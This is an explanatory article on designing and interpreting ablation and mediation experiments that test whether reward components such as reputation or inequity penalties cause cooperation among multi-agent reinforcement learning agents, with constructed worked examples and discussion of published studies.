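# Testing whether one part of the reward causes cooperation in a population of agents: ablation and mediation designs

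## Reward components, cooperation and what an ablation compares

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies computer programs (agents) that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Much of its research on cooperation follows the same steps. Researchers pick a setting in which agents rewarded only for their own payoff fail to cooperate. They add a social component to the reward, such as a penalty for inequality, and cooperation appears. Then they train a new population without that component, and cooperation falls. This last step is an ablation, and researchers usually infer from it that the missing component caused the cooperation. That inference is sometimes right, but the same fall can come about in several different ways.

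### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, individual incentives pull against the interest of the group. The standard laboratory case is the public goods game. Four players hold 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, whoever paid in. If player k contributes x_k tokens, that player's payoff is

20 − x_k + (1.6 / 4) × (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4).

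A token in the pot is therefore worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. For a player choosing between keeping everything and contributing everything, the payoffs are:

| Other players who contribute all 20 tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for keeping | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Payoff for contributing | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

Contributing costs the player 12 tokens in every column. Yet four contributors earn 32 each, and four keepers earn 20.

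*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general definition of a social dilemma, which also covers less stark cases. Everyone must prefer universal cooperation both to universal defection and to being the only cooperator, and there must be at least one reason to defect. The reason can be greed (an agent does better by defecting when most others cooperate), fear (it does better by defecting when most others defect), or both. The game in the table has both. A stag hunt has only fear, so universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable.

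### Why selfish learners defect, and what researchers add

A reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, chooses an action and then receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely, without giving the agent a definition of cooperation.

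When four such agents play the game above, any agent that happens to keep its tokens gets a reward 12 higher than it otherwise would, so the algorithm reinforces keeping. The other three agents bear the loss, but their rewards play no part in that agent's update. Cooperation is even harder to learn in games that unfold over time, because the benefit of a cooperative act may come long after the act and the agent has to learn to connect the two. The purely selfish agents that Hughes and colleagues trained as a baseline in 2018 failed to find good group outcomes in either of the study's two main games.

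The usual remedy is to change the reward. With two social components, an agent learns from

r = r_e + w1·c1 + w2·c2,

where r_e is the payoff from the environment, c1 and c2 are the added components, and the weights w1 and w2 set how much each one counts. Setting a weight to zero removes that component. Researchers often call such terms intrinsic motivations, since they stand for something inside the agent. Three kinds recur:

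- Dislike of inequality. Hughes and colleagues borrowed this one from behavioural economics in 2018. One term penalises an agent for earning more than others (roughly, guilt) and another penalises it for earning less (roughly, envy).
- Concern for reputation. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, penalise an agent whose recent contribution differs from the group average. Falling one unit short costs about 2.7 and exceeding the average by one unit costs about 0.18, so the term mostly punishes lagging behind.
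- A share in others' reward. The agent receives some fraction of what its neighbours earn, so that part of the benefit it creates comes back to it.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward bonus for actions that change what other agents do, with no reference to fairness or generosity.

A constructed example shows how a reward component can change incentives. Suppose the public goods game has an added penalty equal to the number of tokens by which a player falls short of the other three players' average contribution. The payoffs for keeping drop from 20, 28, 36 and 44 to 20, 21.3, 22.7 and 24, while the payoffs for contributing stay at 8, 16, 24 and 32. Contributing now gives the higher payoff, but only if at least two of the others contribute. The game therefore has two stable outcomes instead of one, and which one a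 population reaches will depend on how its agents happen to behave early on.

Some social mechanisms do not fit the additive formula. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent's reputation multiplies part of its payoff. "Removing reputation" could then mean fixing the multiplier at one, which gives back the plain payoff, or at zero, which leaves only a fraction of it. The incentives are the same either way, but in the second case the agent learns from a smaller reward. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) presents a model in which reputation changes how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn, but does not change the reward for cooperative acts.

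### The Clean Up game

Many of these experiments use Clean Up, a simple video game with an orchard and a river. In the usual version, five players move around a grid and earn reward by collecting apples. Pollution builds up in the river and slows apple growth, stopping it altogether past a threshold. Players can clean the river, but cleaning earns no direct reward, and the river is away from the orchard, so a player can't clean and eat at the same time. In the 2025 version, new pollution appears with probability 0.5 at each time step, and apple growth stops once pollution covers 32% of the river. Training episodes last 1,000 steps and start with a saturated river and an empty orchard, so there are no apples to eat until a player cleans the river.

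A player can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Details like these vary between versions, so a cooperation figure from one version is not directly comparable with a figure from another. The Clean Up game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test environments, has seven players and a beam that removes a player from the game for 50 steps instead of imposing a fine. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still uses Clean Up, in experiments with agents of varying altruism.

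Clean Up is a dilemma of greed more than fear, at least for people. Hughes and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play it in groups of five. When everyone cleaned a fair amount, cleaners collected 372 apples each on average, while a lone free rider among cleaners collected 466. When nobody cleaned much, players averaged 110, while a lone cleaner among free riders collected 150.

### Measuring cooperation

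No action in Clean Up is labelled "cooperate", so researchers have to choose how to measure cooperation. They can score individual actions, as *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) does by giving an action 1 if it removes waste from the river and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the share of actions that are cooperative. A similar measure is the share of players who clean for more than a set number of steps. Researchers can also measure total contribution, which is the amount of waste the group removes or the time it spends removing it, or collective return, which is the reward the whole group earns.

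These measures can disagree substantially. In the 2018 experiments, groups of five guilt-prone agents settled into a pattern in which two agents did large amounts of cleaning and the group earned a high return. Such a group would seem only moderately cooperative if cooperation were measured by the share of players who clean. In Harvest, a related game in which cooperation means leaving enough apples for regrowth, envious agents preserved the apples by fining anyone who took too many. The group did well on apple consumption, but the fines took away much of its collective return.

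Even when the measures move together, they can change by different amounts. The 2025 study compared agents that could track each other's contributions with agents that received a very noisy version of that information. This changed the environment and was not an ablation, because the reputation component stayed in place throughout. Cleaning rose from 299 steps to 422, or 41%, while collective return rose from 339 points to 604, or 78%. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2018 that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed incentives, and they also reported how equally agents shared the rewards and how late in the episode the rewards came.

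In an ablation, researchers should compute collective return from r_e alone. If the total includes a penalty term, deleting that term raises the total even when no agent changes its behaviour.

### Ablation, from brains to rewards

The term "ablation" comes from biology. In a lesion study, a neuroscientist damages or removes a region of the brain and looks for a deficit in behaviour. If one appears, the region presumably helps to produce that behaviour. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to engineered systems, according to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025). He argued that even the builders of a complex system often don't know how much each part contributes, and that removing parts is a practical way to find out.

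"Ablation" now refers to two practices. In one, researchers damage a trained network. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, switching off one unit at a time. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points without one unit and by only 1.4 without another. In the other practice, researchers train a new system without the part they are studying. Hütten and colleagues observe that most ablations in deep learning happen before training, and that authors often run them to justify a design they have chosen rather than to learn how the system works.

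Ablating a reward component normally means retraining the agents without it. The reward shapes the policy during learning, but a trained agent with a fixed policy no longer uses it, so deleting the component then would change nothing. This makes the biological analogy a bit misleading, because the experiment is more like raising a second animal without an organ than damaging the organ in an adult, and the second animal may compensate. Meyes and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained damaged image-recognition networks, which recovered most of their lost accuracy within a single round of training, in some cases after losing up to 80% of the filters in a layer. A small drop in cooperation after a reward ablation therefore doesn't show that the component had no effect in the full model (the population trained with every component), because the agents trained without it may have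 learned to cooperate another way.

### What the comparison estimates

A run is one complete training of one population from one random seed. Let Y(1) be the cooperation a run would show with the component in place, and Y(0) the cooperation it would show without it. Statisticians call these the run's potential outcomes. The component's effect on that run is Y(1) − Y(0). The comparison is meant to estimate the average of this difference over runs, which is the ablation effect.

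In medicine, a researcher sees only one of the two possible outcomes for each patient, because the patient either takes the drug or does not. In a simulation, a researcher can run both conditions from the same seed, once with the reward component and once without it. But agents that learn from different rewards act differently, so later random draws affect different events, and the two runs may share little beyond their starting point. In practice, the researcher trains a number of populations under each condition and compares the averages.

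Potential outcomes are defined for whole populations rather than for single agents, because each agent's behaviour is part of every other agent's environment. In the 2018 experiments, one envious agent out of five was enough to sustain the apples in Harvest, whereas guilt worked in Clean Up only when most of the group had it. A complete description of the "with the component" condition therefore includes how many agents have it.

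Now consider a constructed case. A team trains 40 Clean Up populations whose reward contains a reputation penalty and an inequality penalty, and another 40 with the reputation penalty removed. It measures cooperation as the share of players who clean for at least a set number of steps. The average is 0.68 in the full model and 0.30 after the removal, an ablation effect of 0.38. The team would like to conclude that trained agents clean because lagging behind the group costs them reward. It might even want to add that letting players recognise each other raises cooperation by way of reputation, which is a claim about mediation and needs more evidence still. At least four other explanations fit the same two averages:

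- The penalty helped agents discover cleaning early in training and mattered little afterwards. Hughes and colleagues favour roughly this reading of their own 2025 model, where the penalty ended up small next to the reward from apples. If so, some quite unsocial nudge towards the river might have worked as well.
- Removing the penalty changed the size and variability of the reward, and learning algorithms can be sensitive to both. A term of similar size with no link to anyone's contribution might have kept cooperation at 0.68.
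- The reputation penalty works only alongside the inequality penalty. In that case the 0.38 belongs to the combination, and a population with the reputation penalty alone might cooperate no more than a selfish one.
- Each population ends up in one of two states, with cooperation near 0.9 or near 0.1, and the penalty only shifts the odds. If 29 of the 40 full-model runs reach the high state, the average is 0.68. If 10 of the 40 ablated runs do, it is 0.30. No single population would then show anything close to a drop of 0.38.

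## Stating the causal claim before running anything

The team whose average fell from 0.68 to 0.30 wants to write that the reputation penalty caused the cooperation. That sentence can mean at least four things, and populations trained to test one meaning may be useless for testing another. Choosing a meaning before training any populations can avoid the need to train new ones later.

### Four claims that sound alike

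- The penalty contributes to cooperation: with the rest of the reward in place, populations cooperate more with it than without it.
- The penalty is necessary in this setting: with the rest of the reward in place, populations don't cooperate unless they have it.
- The penalty is sufficient in this setting: populations cooperate when the penalty is the only addition to the payoff from the environment.
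- The penalty mediates the effect of something else: an upstream factor, such as whether players can recognise each other, raises cooperation by changing what the penalty does.

The causal claim is about cooperation in a particular setting, defined by the version of the game, the learning algorithm, the size of the group and the weight on each reward component, rather than cooperation in general.

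Contribution concerns averages, whereas necessity and sufficiency concern whether a population cooperates at all, so the team has to fix a cut-off for cooperation in advance, such as at least half of a run's players cleaning. Averages can mislead about necessity and sufficiency. In the version of the constructed case where each population settles near 0.9 or near 0.1, 10 of the 40 populations without the penalty still reached the high state, so the penalty is not strictly necessary. It still contributes, since 29 of 40 populations reached the high state with it. It would be accurate to say that cooperation is rarer without the penalty.

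A claim of sufficiency is about populations the team never trained, those with the reputation penalty and no other social component. It also has to state how many agents have the penalty in their reward. A component can be necessary but not sufficient because it works only in combination with another component. It can also be sufficient but not necessary because another component produces the same effect when it is removed.

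### What the two averages identify

Write C(p, q) for average cooperation, where p is 1 if the reward contains the reputation penalty and 0 if it doesn't, and q does the same for the inequality penalty. The team has measured

ablation effect = C(1, 1) − C(0, 1) = 0.68 − 0.30 = 0.38.

The ablation has not measured C(1, 0) or C(0, 0). Suppose selfish populations, with neither penalty, average 0.10. The ablation effect of 0.38 is then compatible with two different results for populations with the reputation penalty alone. They might also average 0.10, in which case the penalty does nothing by itself, or they might average 0.65, in which case it is nearly enough by itself.

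The comparison identifies the causal effect of the reputation penalty with the inequality penalty at its present weight and the rest of the set-up unchanged. That may be all someone needs to know to decide whether to keep the reputation penalty in this system. The comparison supports the claim that the penalty contributes to cooperation, and it can also support the claim that the penalty is necessary if the team checks the individual runs against the cut-off. It doesn't show whether the penalty is sufficient.

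Mediation is even harder to test, because the test has to vary both the reward term and the factor whose effect it supposedly carries. For the penalty, that factor is recognition, which never varied because players could recognise each other in all 80 populations. The 2025 Clean Up study varied how well agents could track each other's contributions but never removed the reputation term. Its comparison therefore gives the whole effect of tracking, but not how much of that effect depends on the reputation term.

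### Defining the quantities

Let T be identifiability, with T = 1 when players can recognise each other and T = 0 when they can't. The mediator, M, has to be something that T can change. The presence of the reputation term in the reward, though the most obvious candidate, can't be M because the researcher decides whether to include the term, and T doesn't affect that decision.

Whether players can tell each other apart can affect the activity of the reward's penalty component. When they can't, penalties may follow contributions so loosely that agents learn nothing from them. M = 1 for a run in which the penalties track real contributions closely enough, by a measure the team chose beforehand, and M = 0 otherwise. Removing the component forces M to 0, while computing the penalty from the true contributions, regardless of what players can see, forces M to 1.

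Y(t, m) is the cooperation that would occur in a run if the researcher set T to t and M to m. M(t) is the state M would take if the researcher set T to t and left M alone. The outcome of an ordinary run with identifiable players is then Y(1, M(1)).

| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | What identifiability does to cooperation by every path |
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | What identifiability does when the reputation reward is off in every run |
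| Eliminated effect | Total effect − controlled direct effect | How much of the total effect disappears along with the reputation reward |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | What happens, with players identifiable, when the reward goes from the state it would have had without identifiability to the state it has with it |

These formulas describe a single run, and researchers estimate their averages over many runs. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) assumes that one unit's outcome doesn't depend on another unit's treatment. Agents in a shared environment routinely violate this assumption, so T and M here describe whole populations.

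The eliminated effect has a convenient second form. Writing it out and regrouping the terms gives

[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, 0)] − [Y(0, M(0)) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the ordinary ablation effect among populations with identifiable players, and the second is the same effect among populations without them. A team can therefore estimate the eliminated effect by running the same ablation with and without the upstream factor and subtracting. This takes four groups of populations and does not require measuring M.

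The natural indirect effect is harder to identify because it depends on Y(1, M(0)). This is the outcome in a population whose players can recognise each other but whose reputation reward is in the state it would have had if they couldn't. Imai and his co-authors stress that an experiment that sets only the treatment never produces this observation for any unit. They also show that when the outcome and the mediator are both binary, randomising the treatment alone always leaves zero within the possible range of the average indirect effect, so the experiment can't establish even the sign of the effect.

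### VanderWeele's four parts

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele found a way of splitting the total effect that makes the relation between these quantities clear. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, give its formulas for the case where T and M are each either on or off. The derivation is short. Since M is 0 or 1,

Y(t, M) = Y(t, 0) + [Y(t, 1) − Y(t, 0)] × M.

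Let I be the interaction contrast, which measures how much more the reputation reward achieves when players are identifiable than when they aren't:

I = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

Substituting the first line into the total effect and collecting terms gives a sum of four parts:

- controlled direct effect: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- reference interaction: I × M(0)
- mediated interaction: I × [M(1) − M(0)]
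- pure indirect effect: [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)]

In Clean Up, a controlled direct effect could arise because players who recognise each other learn to fine free riders, which needs no reputation reward. The reference interaction comes from runs where the reputation reward would have been active even without identifiability, and identifiability makes it more effective. In a mediated interaction, identifiability both switches the reward on and makes it more effective. The pure indirect effect arises when identifiability only switches the reward on, and the reward would have raised cooperation just as much among anonymous players.

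The last two parts, mediated interaction and pure mediation, are easy to confuse. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate the difference with medical examples that they admit are simplified. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because the tissue recovers once it stops. This is a mediated interaction because reflux is needed both to cause the inflammation and for the inflammation to lead to cancer. Heavy radiation damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even long after the radiation has gone, so this is pure mediation.

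In clownfish, the whole effect of a group of males on offspring is mediated interaction. All clownfish are born male, and in a group of males one turns female. The group is the cause and the female is the mediator. Neither the males nor the female can have offspring alone, and no female exists without a group of males first, so the other three parts of the effect are zero.

The natural indirect effect is the sum of the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. The eliminated effect is that sum plus the reference interaction, I × M(0).

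Some authors define the indirect effect with the cause absent, as Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which leaves only the pure indirect effect. By that definition the clownfish case has no mediation, which seems strange because the effect passes entirely through the female. Anyone who reports a "mediated share" should state which definition they used.

### A worked example

This example is constructed. Average cooperation under the four combinations is:

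| | Reputation reward inactive (M = 0) | Reputation reward active (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Players not identifiable (T = 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Players identifiable (T = 1) | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If no one intervenes on the reward, it becomes active in 25% of runs without identifiability and 75% of runs with it. Suppose also that whether it becomes active in a given run is unrelated to how cooperative that run would have been under any of the four combinations.

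With identifiable players and the component in place, average cooperation is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.675. Without identifiable players it is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25. Removing the component forces M to 0 in both cases, so the averages drop to 0.30 and 0.20. A team that trained all four groups would see this:

| | Component in place | Component removed | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
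| Players not identifiable | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Players identifiable | 0.675 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Effect of identifiability | 0.425 | 0.10 | 0.325 |

The total effect of identifiability is 0.425. The interaction contrast is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.30, and the four parts are:

| Part | Calculation | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.10 | 23.5% |
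| Reference interaction | 0.30 × 0.25 | 0.075 | 17.6% |
| Mediated interaction | 0.30 × (0.75 − 0.25) | 0.15 | 35.3% |
| Pure indirect effect | (0.40 − 0.20) × (0.75 − 0.25) | 0.10 | 23.5% |

Ablation in both arms eliminates 0.325, or 76% of the total effect, while the natural indirect effect is 0.25, or 59%. Reporting from the four groups that "76% of the effect of identifiability goes through reputation" would overstate the mediated share by nearly a third.

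The ordinary two-group ablation does worse. Its averages here are 0.675 and 0.30, which round to the figures the team started with. A reader who knew the total effect was 0.425 might divide the difference between the averages, 0.375, by it and credit reputation with 88% of the effect. This percentage has no causal meaning, because 0.05 of the 0.375 is cooperation that the reputation reward would have produced without identifiability.

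The traditional statistical shortcut multiplies the effect of T on M by the effect of M on Y. Here T raises the chance of an active reward by 0.5, but an active reward raises cooperation by 0.20 among anonymous players and by 0.50 among identifiable ones, so the product could be 0.10 or 0.25. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains that this method assumes the cause and the mediator don't interact, and that examining mediation and interaction separately gives inaccurate estimates when one variable both mediates the effect and interacts with the cause.

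The eliminated effect also depends on whether the researcher holds the mediator on or off. Ablation holds it off, which here eliminates 76% of the total effect. If the team instead forced the reputation reward to be active in every run, with and without identifiable players, identifiability would raise cooperation from 0.40 to 0.80. The controlled direct effect would then be 0.40, and the eliminated effect would be only 0.025, or 6% of the total, even though the populations are the same and the natural indirect effect is 0.25 in both cases. The claim that "fixing reputation eliminates most of the effect" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also reports whether the reward was fixed on or off.

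Percentages are also meaningful only when all parts of the effect have the same sign. If identifiable players without a reputation reward cooperated at 0.10 instead of 0.30, perhaps because they spent their time fining each other, the total effect would be 0.375 and the eliminated effect 0.475. Reputation's share of the total effect would then be 127%. When the signs differ, a team should report the size of each part and leave out the percentages.

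### When ablation does measure mediation

The eliminated effect exceeds the natural indirect effect by I × M(0), so the two are equal when that product is zero. This happens, for example, if I is zero in every run, meaning that the reputation reward has the same effect on cooperation in a population of strangers as in one whose members know each other. That is implausible for most social mechanisms.

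The more useful way is for M(0) to be zero, meaning that the component is inert without the upstream factor. Gao and his co-authors note that the reference interaction vanishes for any individual whose mediator, without the cause, already sits at the reference level. Ikram and VanderWeele use the same condition to rule it out in their examples. Putting M(0) = 0 into the definition gives

natural indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, 0).

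The right-hand side is the full model minus the ablation. So when the component has no effect without the upstream factor, the ordinary two-group comparison estimates the natural indirect effect, and the untestable term disappears. The team still needs a group without identifiability to confirm that the component has no effect there and to compute the total effect.

Suppose the reward in the same example is never active without identifiability. Cooperation without identifiability falls to 0.20, and the total effect rises to 0.675 − 0.20 = 0.475. The controlled direct effect is still 0.10. The reference interaction is zero, the mediated interaction is 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the pure indirect effect is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The eliminated effect and the natural indirect effect are both 0.375, or 79% of the total.

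A team can't confirm the condition just by checking that ablation makes no difference when identifiability is absent. In a second constructed world, the reputation reward is active in 25% of runs without identifiability but has no effect in them, so Y(0, 1) is 0.20 instead of 0.40. The four groups average 0.675, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, the same as when the reward is never active without identifiability, so more training runs in those groups would not distinguish the two worlds. The eliminated effect is again 0.375, but the interaction contrast is now 0.50, the reference interaction is 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the natural indirect effect is only 0.25.

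To tell them apart, the team has to record M by logging whether the penalties tracked contributions in the populations without identifiability. The design alone can answer this if the environment hides contributions completely and the code sets the penalty to zero whenever it has nothing to compare, because the component is then inactive. A design that only adds noise to the information, as the 2025 study did, does not guarantee that the component has no effect.

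### Estimating the indirect effect in other cases

If the component is sometimes active without the upstream factor, the four groups aren't enough to estimate the natural indirect effect. The value of 0.25 in the first version of the example also depended on assuming that the state of the reward was unrelated to how a run would have turned out anyway. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, call the general version of this assumption sequential ignorability, which means that the mediator is as good as random given the treatment and whatever the researcher measured beforehand.

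This can easily fail in a simulation. Suppose that in some runs the agents happen to wander to the river early. Their contributions soon differ, which activates the penalty, but these populations might have learned to clean without it. Runs with an active penalty then look more cooperative for reasons that have little to do with the penalty.

A tempting way round the problem is to run two clean experiments, one setting T and measuring M, the other setting M and measuring Y. If identifiability activates the reward and the reward raises cooperation, surely the one works through the other. Imai, Keele and their co-authors built a hypothetical population to show that it doesn't follow:

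| Share of population | What the treatment does to the mediator | What the mediator does to the outcome | Effect through the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Switches it on | Lowers it by 1 | −1 |
| 30% | Nothing (always off) | Raises it by 1 | 0 |
| 10% | Switches it off | Lowers it by 1 | +1 |
| 30% | Nothing (always on) | Raises it by 1 | 0 |

On average the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2, and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2, yet the average effect through the mediator is −0.2. The mediator raises the outcome only in units where the treatment doesn't change the mediator. There is no reason to expect anything this extreme in Clean Up, but training runs differ from seed to seed, and two positive averages can hide those differences.

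Ablating the mediator both with and without the treatment (the four-group design) would have given the correct answer here. With the mediator forced off, the outcome averages 0.4 whether or not the treatment is present. With the mediator left alone, it averages 0.4 with the treatment and 0.6 without, so the eliminated effect is −0.2. This is correct because the mediator's effect on each unit is the same with and without the treatment, so the eliminated effect includes no interaction. The design handles differences between runs well but is poorly suited to interaction between the treatment and the mediator.

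*Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) describes a crossover design in which the researcher records the mediator under one treatment, then switches the treatment and holds the mediator at the recorded value. With human subjects, the first round may affect the second, but a simulated population can start afresh from the same seed. The team trains a population without identifiability and records whether the reputation reward was active. It then trains the same seed with identifiable players and holds the reward in the recorded state. Average cooperation across seeds in the second runs estimates Y(1, M(0)) directly, even if some seeds are more cooperative than others. In the first version of the example, this average would be 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.425, so the natural indirect effect would be 0.675 − 0.425 = 0.25.

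This works only if forcing the reward into a state has the same effect as the run reaching that state on its own, which is Imai's assumption of no manipulation effect. The assumption could fail here because a run with an inactive reward may still receive noisy penalties, while a run with the component removed receives none. The team should also force the state of the reward rather than replay recorded penalties. Penalties copied from another run would be unrelated to what the agents were now doing, so even an active reward would stop being active.

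Treating the mediator as either on or off is also a simplification. The strength of a real penalty varies over training and depends on how the agents behave, so a mediation estimate applies only to the summary of that strength that the team chose. Teams that suspect two mediators have to divide the effect into many more parts, and Gao and colleagues need ten.

### Is interaction part of a mechanism?

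Researchers disagree about how much the eliminated effect reveals about mechanisms, because they disagree about what a mechanism is. In their 2011 and 2013 papers, Imai and his co-authors define a mechanism as a process by which the cause affects the outcome through an intermediate variable, and they measure it by the natural indirect effect. They acknowledge an older definition, from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, of a mechanism as a set of components that together always produce the outcome. But they argue that an interaction alone doesn't establish a process, because the mediator's effect can vary with the treatment even if the treatment never changes the mediator.

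The political scientists Acharya, Blackwell and Sen take the broader view that explaining an effect includes explaining the context in which it occurs, so a mechanism can include interactions as well as processes. A large eliminated effect is then evidence that the intermediate variable belongs to the mechanism, through a process, an interaction or both. They accept that their design can't separate the two. But it doesn't require assuming that an unmanipulated mediator is as good as randomly assigned, which they consider implausible in many experiments.

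This disagreement is unusually sharp for reward ablations, because a reward component is often active all the time. Suppose the code computes the reputation penalty from true contributions whether or not the players can recognise each other. In the constructed example, M is then 1 in every intact run. Identifiability raises cooperation from 0.40 to 0.80 with the component and from 0.20 to 0.30 without it. The total effect is 0.40, and the eliminated effect is 0.30, or 75% of the total. The natural indirect effect is zero, because identifiability does not change the reward. Reputation is therefore a large part of the mechanism by which identifiability works on the broad view, but no part of it on the narrow view.

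The disagreement is only partly about wording, because the two readings lead to different expectations. If identifiability worked purely by switching the reward on, a designer could get the same cooperation by leaving the players anonymous and switching the reward on by hand. A reader who took "identifiability works through reputation" in its everyday sense would expect this to work. But in the always-active case, the reward is already on among anonymous players, and they cooperate at 0.40 instead of 0.80. It therefore seems better to keep "through", "via" and "mediates" for the natural indirect effect. For an eliminated effect, "the effect of identifiability depends on the reputation reward" is as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

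### The arms each claim needs

Every row below assumes that removing the component changes nothing else about learning. The "cut-off" is the level of cooperation the team chose in advance, and the upstream factor in the running example is identifiability. No row requires the team to manipulate the agents' behavior, such as how much they clean; doing so would test a different mediator.

| Claim | Groups of populations to train | Result that supports it |
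|---|---|---|
| The component contributes, given the rest of the reward | Full model; full model without the component | Higher average cooperation in the full model |
| The component is necessary in this setting | The same two groups | Runs reach the cut-off in the full model and fail to without the component |
| The component is sufficient in this setting | Component as the only social term; no social term | Runs reach the cut-off with the component alone and fail to with no social term |
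| The upstream factor raises cooperation | Factor present; factor absent; component in place in both | Higher average cooperation with the factor |
| The factor's effect depends on the component, by mediation or interaction | Factor present and absent, each with and without the component (four groups) | Non-zero eliminated effect: the ablation effect differs with and without the factor |
| The component mediates the factor's effect, and is inert without the factor | Factor present, with and without the component; factor absent, component in place and its activity logged | The log shows no activity without the factor, and ablation lowers cooperation with it |
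| The component mediates the factor's effect, and is sometimes active without the factor | Factor absent, activity logged; factor present; factor present with activity forced, seed by seed, to the logged state | Higher cooperation when activity takes its own course than when the team forces it to the logged state |

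## Removing the component without changing anything else

Strictly speaking, a team cannot delete the reputation penalty and leave the rest of learning unchanged, although the table of arms above assumes it can. Deleting the penalty changes the incentive the team wants to study, but it also changes the size and variability of the reward, and often how much the agents explore and how fast they learn. The team has to work out which of these side effects could plausibly have lowered cooperation and add a control for each.

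### What to remove

A social mechanism usually combines information about what others have done with a reward term that depends on that information. Agents can use the information even without the reward term. For example, an agent that sees its neighbours' reputations might learn to cooperate with those who have good ones because it earns more reward that way. "Removing reputation" can therefore mean deleting the reward term, hiding the information, or both.

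Ren and colleagues tried more than one of these with LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), their 2025 method in which reputation multiplies part of the payoff. They placed 400 agents on a square grid with wrap-around edges, so that each agent has four neighbours. In every round an agent either cooperates or defects, and it plays that action against all four. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. Each agent then rates its neighbours, and an agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives. Every agent learns two policies, one for cooperating and one for rating. The cooperation policy learns from

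r = β × payoff + (1 − β) × P × payoff,

where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the agent learns from the plain payoff.

The study compares three kinds of population. The first uses the full method. The second sets β to 1, which removes reputation from the reward, but agents still rate each other and see reputations. The third, the baseline, has no reputations, and agents see only their neighbours' previous actions. Each condition had five training runs of 10,000 episodes, with 20 rounds per episode, and the cooperation figures are averages over the last ten episodes.

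Ren and colleagues tested a weak and a strong version of each of three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever its neighbour does. In the snowdrift game, it gets a higher payoff by doing the opposite of its neighbour, and in the stag hunt by doing the same.

| Game | T, S | No reputation | Reputation seen but not rewarded | Full LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
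| Prisoner's dilemma, weak | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, strong | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift, weak | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift, strong | 1.3, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt, weak | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt, strong | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The ablation effect of the reward term is 0.98 in the strong prisoner's dilemma and at most 0.05 everywhere else. A team that had tested only the strong version would have attributed nearly all the cooperation to the reward term, whereas testing only the weak version would have led it to conclude that seeing reputations is almost enough. Ren and colleagues conclude that reward shaping is crucial for sustaining cooperation, particularly in strong dilemmas. Their figures support this for the strong prisoner's dilemma, but in the other five rows cooperation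 without the term was already at 0.95 or above, so the term could add very little.

The ablation in the middle column changes the information in reputations as well as the reward. Ren and colleagues describe the ablated agents as training their two policies separately. In full LR2 the training is linked, because the rating policy learns from how an agent's ratings change its neighbours' later behaviour. Once ratings stop affecting anyone's reward, that influence mostly disappears, and a "good" reputation may come to mean something different. A cleaner test would freeze the rating policies from fully trained LR2 populations and use them to produce reputations in both arms.

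Comparing the middle column with the baseline has a similar problem, because the baseline agents see past actions instead of reputations. The study also has no population in which reputation affects the reward but agents can't see reputations, so it can't show whether the effect of one part depends on the other.

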